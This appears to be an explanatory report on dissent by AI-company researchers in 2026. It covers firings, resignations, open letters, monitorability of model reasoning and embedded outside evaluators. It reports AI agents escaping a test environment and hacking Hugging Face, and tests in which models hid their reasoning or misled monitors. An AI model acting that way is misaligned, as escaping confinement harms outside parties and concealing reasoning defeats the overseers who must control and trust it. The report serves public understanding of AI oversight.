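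Anthropic did not comment at first. By 10 September a spokesperson was defending "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson cited the company's tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. That policy was weaker evidence than it sounded, because in February Anthropic had dropped a commitment to act alone under it, as The Next Web noted. The spokesperson also said the world would benefit if the industry found a lawful and verifiable way to pace its releases. Anthropic thus accepted much of what Coxon had said about competition, but presented it as a reason for companies to act together.

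Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reported that Republican senator Ted Cruz called the posts "highly concerning" and that independent senator Bernie Sanders renewed his call for a ban on superintelligence. Both senators were already working on AI legislation.

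On 5 October, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin. He thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI" on the current path, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Asked about a proposed "kill switch" for rogue systems, he said it might help for a while but that companies needed to slow development of the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, told the council that the company had strong policies against retaliation. She said she did not know whether it had dismissed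 some other researchers for sharing information.

It is unclear whether Coxon changed anything at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned. But in July more than a thousand employees across the industry had already asked for a way to slow down, and in August Anthropic had promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Coxon had evidently not persuaded the company to make the change he wanted most by November, when its shares began trading. He stood outside its headquarters that day and said it should refuse to let AI systems build their own successors, which he accused it of planning to start as early as the following year.

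### Is it safer to leave?

Judging from these cases, AI companies seem to tolerate criticism more readily from people who leave than from employees who also deal with outsiders. The table sorts the cases by what each person did before leaving.

| Researcher | Objection while employed | Contact with outsiders while employed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google | Paper and internal email | Wrote the paper with outside academics | Google ended her employment |
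| Mitchell, Google | Same paper; public criticism | Public posts; allegedly moved files out of the company | Dismissed |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Memorandum to the board | Sent another document to three researchers | Dismissed |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI | Opposed a planned product | None known | Dismissed on a charge she denies |
| Leike, OpenAI | Argued with leaders | None known | Resigned, then criticised |
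| Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Little known | None known | Resigned; risked his equity to keep his right to criticise |
| Sharma, Anthropic | Little known | None known | Resigned with a public letter |
| Hitzig, OpenAI | Little known | None known | Resigned with a newspaper article |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Told his managers | Met Kokotajlo privately | Resigned, then criticised |
| Hubinger and Marks, Anthropic | Public posts | The posts themselves | No known penalty |

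Of the five people who openly or allegedly shared something outside their company while employed there, three lost their jobs. None of the five who resigned before criticising their company is known to have suffered for it, although Kokotajlo had reason to expect he would.

A company's calm reply to a resignation letter is weak evidence of how it would have treated an employee who wrote the same thing and stayed, because a company has few ways to punish someone who has already left. It can sue, warn other employers or withhold money, and OpenAI's exit agreements show that at least one company had prepared to withhold money.

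Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs after publicly endorsing Coxon's description of the danger, but they did not endorse his charge that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. Anthropic itself speaks of "unprecedented risks", so they contradicted its official position only in part, mainly where Hubinger doubted that it was on track to solve the problem. They also published opinions, whereas Google accused Mitchell, and OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner, of passing on confidential material. The companies may care more about employees sharing confidential documents than about their contact with outsiders. Concern about documents would not explain Gebru's case, since nobody accused her of a leak, and neither concern would explain Beiermeister's.

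The employer could matter as much as the researcher's conduct. All the lenient treatment of outspoken current staff comes from Anthropic, and all the dismissals come from Google and OpenAI. These cases therefore can't show how much the response depended on the researcher taking a disagreement outside the company and how much on the company's usual practice. OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers in October 2026, but that doesn't resolve the question.

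Hirschman's account of exit and voice assumes that leaving usually requires no sacrifice, but Kokotajlo and Coxon both put equity at risk by resigning. Leaving also did not end their influence. Coxon had spoken to a few managers as an employee, but in one night after he resigned he reached more people than he could have with any memo.

The table covers eleven people over six years at three companies that now employ thousands. The pattern would disappear if two or three other researchers had objected, talked to outsiders and kept their jobs without anyone reporting it.

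## What is known about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026?

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three AI safety researchers. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni believe the company punished them for their safety work, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Both sides have made several public statements, but neither has published the messages or documents that would show who is right.

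### The three researchers and their objection

Korbak wrote his doctorate on training language models to behave as people intend, and worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models work against their developers' intentions. Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, then helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

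All three were worried about monitorability, which is how far people can follow what an AI model is doing by reading its written reasoning. In late 2024 OpenAI released models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. People can read this writing, called a chain of thought, and may catch a model preparing to do something harmful or dishonest. The chain of thought is an imperfect guide, and it becomes less useful if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, passing information through a stack of layers for each piece. In a newer design called recurrent depth, information from later layers goes back through earlier ones before the model produces the next piece. This lets the model do more work for each piece of text, so it can solve a problem while writing less.

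OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, uses recurrent depth, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its documentation. In one independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without written notes were 8.6 times those of the next best model. Some of this gap may be because a more capable model needs fewer notes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His reply is more convincing for Astra than for later models, which could send information back through the layers many more times.

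In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a position paper on preserving monitorability, which Wang co-authored. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that Pachocki and about two dozen others could read. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he said he had discussed with a board member and a senior executive. These details come from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

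Unlike Szilard's petition, the objection therefore reached people who could act on it. It was also fairly mild, since OpenAI's leaders said they shared the concern and Balesni was asking all the companies to make a joint commitment.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the attack and made Korbak the technical contact. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to be sure outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property.

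METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Balesni was already discussing model designs with Greenblatt, and Korbak was now in contact with him about the investigation. Korbak said they communicated through OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused" but also warned against a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats. The investigators found that some of the researchers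 had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically.

About a week later, OpenAI called Korbak, Wang and Balesni to simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October, the day the news broke. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

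### The letter of 8 October

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. They addressed it to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its September promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to back away from it.
- It should preserve monitorability. As long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
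- It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside organisations, and set out clearly how staff may work with those organisations.

The researchers asked OpenAI to share the letter widely among its staff because they thought the abrupt dismissals and the rumours that followed had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They did not ask for their jobs back.

OpenAI's leaders had seen the letter before it became public. In a memo to staff on 7 October, an unnamed research leader wrote that they "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. On 9 October OpenAI stated publicly that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press (2026). The company called this a breach of trust but did not describe the breach.

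Agreeing with the letter required little of OpenAI, because the company had already promised to admit auditors and had often praised monitorability. The blogger thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed strong support for the three recommendations whether or not it was sincere. Its agreement would become substantive if, for example, it gave up a more capable design to keep the model's reasoning readable.

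### Where the accounts differ

Each researcher has described the reason OpenAI gave for the dismissal. The table combines their letter, the *Wall Street Journal* investigation and the posts NPR quoted in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, which KJZZ published.

| Researcher | Reason given, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
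|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked secrets | He had permission, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The same comment about Signal |
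| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. If OpenAI is right, the researchers' accounts leave out something important, either because they chose to omit it or because nobody told them, and OpenAI does not appear to have said which.

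The researchers' account is also incomplete. Their letter does not mention their use of Signal or disappearing messages, which became public later in October. The messages could have helped settle whether the researchers shared anything confidential, but neither side can use any that the app has deleted.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Korbak and Balesni used disappearing messages with an outside researcher | Agreed |
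| Wang had access to an executive's inbox | Agreed |
| The three gave confidential information to outsiders | Disputed |
| They broke a clear rule | Disputed |
| Their safety work contributed to the dismissals | Disputed |
| Who gave The Information its story | Unknown |
| What the further misconduct was | Not public |

The letter also mentions a rumour that one or more of the researchers had shared a memo meant for the board. They said OpenAI had never raised this with them and that they thought the rumour rested on a mistaken assumption. There is no public evidence that sharing the memo is the further misconduct OpenAI refers to.

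### Was the stated reason a pretext?

Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". Outsiders can rarely observe an employer's motive, so courts and investigators look for indirect signs of it. The useful ones here are the timing, whether the employer gave written reasons, whether its explanations are consistent, how it treated comparable staff, and how clear the rule was.

The timing of the dismissals is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive, because the dissent and the suspected leak concerned the same subject in the same months. OpenAI dismissed the three within about two months of the proposal on monitorability and a few weeks after Sam Altman promised outside auditors more access. Those dates could suggest retaliation, but they fit a leak inquiry just as well, because the inquiry began after the September article and ended with the dismissals. Timing can be stronger evidence in other cases,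 such as that of Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI. He claims in a lawsuit that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

OpenAI had also tolerated open criticism until then. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so, while Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent. Their posts, which thezvi quotes, make it less likely that OpenAI dismissed them simply for speaking out, but the company may have become less tolerant, as the letter suggests.

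The researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they were accused of mishandling, and the record favours them on this point. The EPA, by contrast, gave the employees it dismissed a notice that set out the charge and the reasoning, which they could then dispute. A private company usually has no duty to do this, and even one with a good reason for a dismissal may say little in public to protect a secret, the privacy of former staff or its position in a future lawsuit. Those concerns are a weaker excuse for not telling the three researchers privately, as Balesni has invited OpenAI to do. OpenAI may have become more careful after the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said the company had told him exactly why it dismissed him. thezvi thinks that explanation made OpenAI look worse.

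Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argued that the reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though the meetings took place at the same time. Different reasons are not necessarily inconsistent, since one inquiry can find that three people did different things. What OpenAI told each researcher is harder to reconcile with what it told reporters. Korbak says the only reason the company gave him was how he communicated with METR, whereas OpenAI says the misconduct went further. Wang says the only reason she was given was the email access, but OpenAI says it did not object to that access. It may have objected to something she did with the email, but it has not said so.

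Korbak's account has changed a little too. He first wrote that OpenAI had given him no details, but later said its leaders had cited the disappearing messages. Both statements could be true if he sees the messages as part of how he communicated with METR, for which Greenblatt was working.

The best evidence would probably come from how OpenAI treated comparable staff. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition to slow AI development, and there is no public sign that the company dismissed the rest of them, so signing was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed. The colleagues who helped Balesni write his proposal and the other people security staff questioned are closer comparisons. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if people who made the same argument only through approved channels still have their jobs. If other employees sent disappearing messages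 to outsiders and were not dismissed, that would support the researchers' explanation. Korbak called such messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley, and if he is right, other OpenAI staff probably used them too.

OpenAI also says its policies were clear, but the letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with the company developing its policies as it went along. The letter's account is plausible for contact with METR, which OpenAI had only just brought in, but less so for the internal designs of models, which any AI company would expect its staff to keep secret. Anthropic's later agreement with METR states that employees should share information except in certain categories, including "model architectures". The three researchers asked OpenAI for written rules of this kind. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal, but that doesn't mean it had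 forbidden its use, and the text of the policy is not public.

Another possibility is that OpenAI found real breaches but punished them more harshly because the three researchers were inconvenient, or because managers were anxious after a summer of attacks by the company's own agents. Balesni said part of him hoped the cause was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

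### Reactions inside and outside OpenAI

Former OpenAI employees openly criticised the dismissals, including Girish Sastry, who wrote that the company gave vague explanations and expected people to forget. Current employees said nothing in public, according to thezvi. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. This would be a chilling effect, which is likely when employees don't know what the three did wrong and so can't be sure of avoiding it. But the reports of fear are second-hand and come from people in dispute with OpenAI, and some staff may have kept quiet because they believed the company or did not know whom to believe.

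On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. Their 11 sets of questions included what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November but, as members of the minority party, could not compel a reply.

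The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had dismissed for sharing information with an outside group. This sympathetic description still concedes part of the company's case, because the researchers deny sharing anything confidential. The lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

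In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three researchers objected that the arrangement fell short of what Altman had promised. They had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but that had not happened by then.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The opening paragraphs, which summarise the state's case, do not mention the dismissals or otherwise connect the lawsuit with the three researchers. They blame the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and they quote a warning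 by unnamed "current and former employees" about losing control of AI. The quoted words do not appear in the letter of 8 October. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that Korbak, Wang or Balesni has brought a legal claim against OpenAI. In a lawsuit, they could ask a court to order the company to hand over its policies, the findings of its inquiry and records of how it had treated other staff. OpenAI could also demand any surviving messages they sent to Greenblatt.

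## What have joint letters by AI researchers changed?

A joint letter protects its signers because there are many of them, and it shows executives that more than one person has the same complaint. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in one afternoon in October 2026, but it could hardly have dismissed the hundreds of employees who had signed a petition that July. Staff at AI companies have written joint letters since at least 2018. The early ones mostly asked employers to stop doing something, while the largest, in 2026, asked the government to act and had the employers' support.

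### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google had a contract to work on it. By April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". The number of signatories later reached about 4,000.

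Google at first defended its work on Project Maven by saying it was not for offensive use, and about a dozen employees resigned in protest. In June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published a set of AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would still work with the military in other areas. This was substantive absorption, because Google changed the disputed decision and adopted a rule for later ones. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

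Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years. The company removed them in February 2025, and two senior executives wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI. By then, several of Google's rivals were also working with the armed forces. The pledges were only company policy, so Google could withdraw them without asking the staff who had won them.

### A Right to Warn

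In June 2024 thirteen people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter Daniel Kokotajlo helped organise. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The group addressed all companies building advanced AI, and argued that as long as government oversight was weak, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

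| Demand | What followed |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested pay for it | OpenAI had already released most former staff from such terms in May |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI offered its own hotline; California later required large developers to set up an anonymous internal process |
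| A culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised their employers openly in 2026 |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | No frontier developer is known to have agreed |

Companies had most reason to resist the fourth demand, because it would have let an employee decide when a confidential document should become public.

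### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human oversight, and the government moved to cut the company off. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected.

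Hundreds of employees of those two companies then signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", which could work only if nobody knew where the others stood. By signing, staff at rival companies could at least show each other their position.

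OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days. It said the contract limited both uses, and it tightened the wording on surveillance after further criticism. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how binding the limits are. The signers got some of the language they wanted, but they had asked OpenAI to stand with Anthropic, and it took the contract instead. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Anthropic's researchers had complicated the company's later efforts to strike a deal with the Pentagon.

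### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules for slowing the whole industry if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

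*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from that day, with 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total reached 1,224 by the next day. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind had signed.

The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the petition. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition was therefore closer to joint lobbying than to dissent. Even so, almost a quarter of the signers withheld their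 names, which suggests some still saw a risk in signing.

The companies could agree so easily because the signers asked nothing of them. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down but fear slowing down alone, so the signers turned to a government that could bind them all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, thought the wording played down the danger. He objected, for example, to an opening sentence about AI's potential to create a better future. thezvi shared some of his complaints but thought a blunter text would have won fewer signatures.

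The government the signers were petitioning was already delaying some models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had spent two months restricting advanced systems and releasing them selectively, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The signers wanted a deliberate, international system in place of these case-by-case decisions.

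### From staff organising to Amodei's essay

OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face led employees at several companies to meet and discuss what to do. Much of that discussion became public when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote. In a *New York Times* article republished by The Irish Times, a dozen employees at four companies described encrypted chats and private dinners.

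Some staff urged their executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aimed to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

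On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities. He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could teach researchers little about the dangers of later ones. Current models could teach them a great deal, he argued, so an extra year or two would be well spent on alignment. He proposed three steps:

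- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, and Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

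Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He borrowed the petition's phrase but attributed his change of mind to the growing use of AI to build its successors and to the Hugging Face attack. Staff had been pressing for caution over the same events, so it is hard to say how much they influenced him.

### What evaluators were promised and what they got

Amodei promised to give a team of third-party evaluators "employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI the same day.

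Putting the promise into practice led to arguments over secrecy. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

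Later that month Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the terms. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's arrangement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI, as thezvi and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe them.

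| Term | September promise | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ongoing and employee-like | Six people with laptops, office space and roughly the access of internal risk teams | Six people for four months, with access to agreed models, code and data |
| Subject | Whether the company keeps its commitments; incidents; training | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers |
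| Contact with staff | Like that of an employee | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Withheld | Not specified | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Information OpenAI holds back for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | Key findings "without editorial control" | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |

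Contact with staff matters because employees who disagree with their managers can tell an evaluator where to look. If an unapproved OpenAI employee approaches the evaluator Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would probably deter a nervous employee. Apollo also can't publish what an employee has said without OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement.

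OpenAI's other agreements are also narrow. Transluce has six weeks, and METR's first study covers a single training run. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the main purpose of the original promise. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

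Anthropic's terms for METR are much closer to the promise, but the ban on architecture leaves a large gap. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had been worried about designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

Independence is also a problem, because the companies choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator in September and is funding Accenture's work directly, although the two firms already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported.

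METR's report of 5 November examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a project that began before Amodei's promise and was separate from it. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

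Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted evidence could have shown other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. There is some reason to trust it, because in May METR (2026) had publicly judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

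### Did the companies slow down?

METR's measurements ended in October, only weeks after Amodei's essay, so they are weak evidence of whether his call had any effect. They do show how far Anthropic would have to change course. METR found no strong obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that forecast. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to that policy.

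Both companies delayed some work, but neither announced a general halt. OpenAI paused some internal training and postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria, while Anthropic delayed a stage of pretraining to improve security. OpenAI still released two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Five days later, Pachocki called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people had reliable ways to control them.

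In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also regulate the pace of frontier development and set speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomed much of the proposal but judged that neither company had given evaluators the full access it promised.

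By the tests used earlier, absorption has been partly substantive on outside scrutiny, more so at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Outsiders can now see things they could not see before, and a company would find it awkward to withdraw that access. The delays were also real, but attacks by the companies' own agents explain them at least as well as the petition does. On the pace of development, absorption was still nominal at the end of November. The companies had adopted the word "pacing" but had not published a limit on their rate of progress.

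### How governments responded

The two governments whose agreement mattered most responded with suspicion. President Trump rejected a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and later called demands for a slowdown a "hoax". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

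On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and Trump praised executives for their "tremendous self-policing". The accord's wording is much weaker than a requirement for employee-like access. thezvi noticed that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four agreements in November, but did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

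The White House came closest to meeting the petition's demand with a plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments build trust, but it would not give either a way to slow development.

Congress was more sympathetic than the president. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new regulatory agency. No federal law setting a pace for AI development is known to have passed by December 2026. Staff may have had more effect on state legislation. Curi reported that OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company away from opposing regulation. OpenAI said its positions depended mainly on how fast its technology was advancing.

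### Why companies listen to researchers

The best AI researchers are so scarce that in 2025 companies competed for a few of them with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and losing one to a rival is serious. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to put safety first and accept regulation to keep these researchers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised.

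Recruitment gives researchers influence even before they take a job. Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few do, he claimed, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. thezvi suspected that some candidates might name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic.

People outside AI companies also listen to researchers because the researchers seem to be arguing against their own financial interest. After Axios reported on 24 November that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some models were too dangerous to release, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the staff directly. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Some described tests in which models hid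 their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them, and some wanted new training to stop.

The same report described employees who feared that their leaders would put profit first. OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Both companies left the decision to slow down with management, and staff had already seen from the October dismissals at OpenAI that its tolerance had limits.

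### What limits their influence

Stock-market listings give executives a new group of investors to satisfy. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and OpenAI was planning to list. Investors who bought shares expecting fast growth will probably object to a long delay. A listing can also make it easier for employees to speak out, because those who can sell their shares lose less by resigning. But employees who keep their shares have more reason to want the price to rise.

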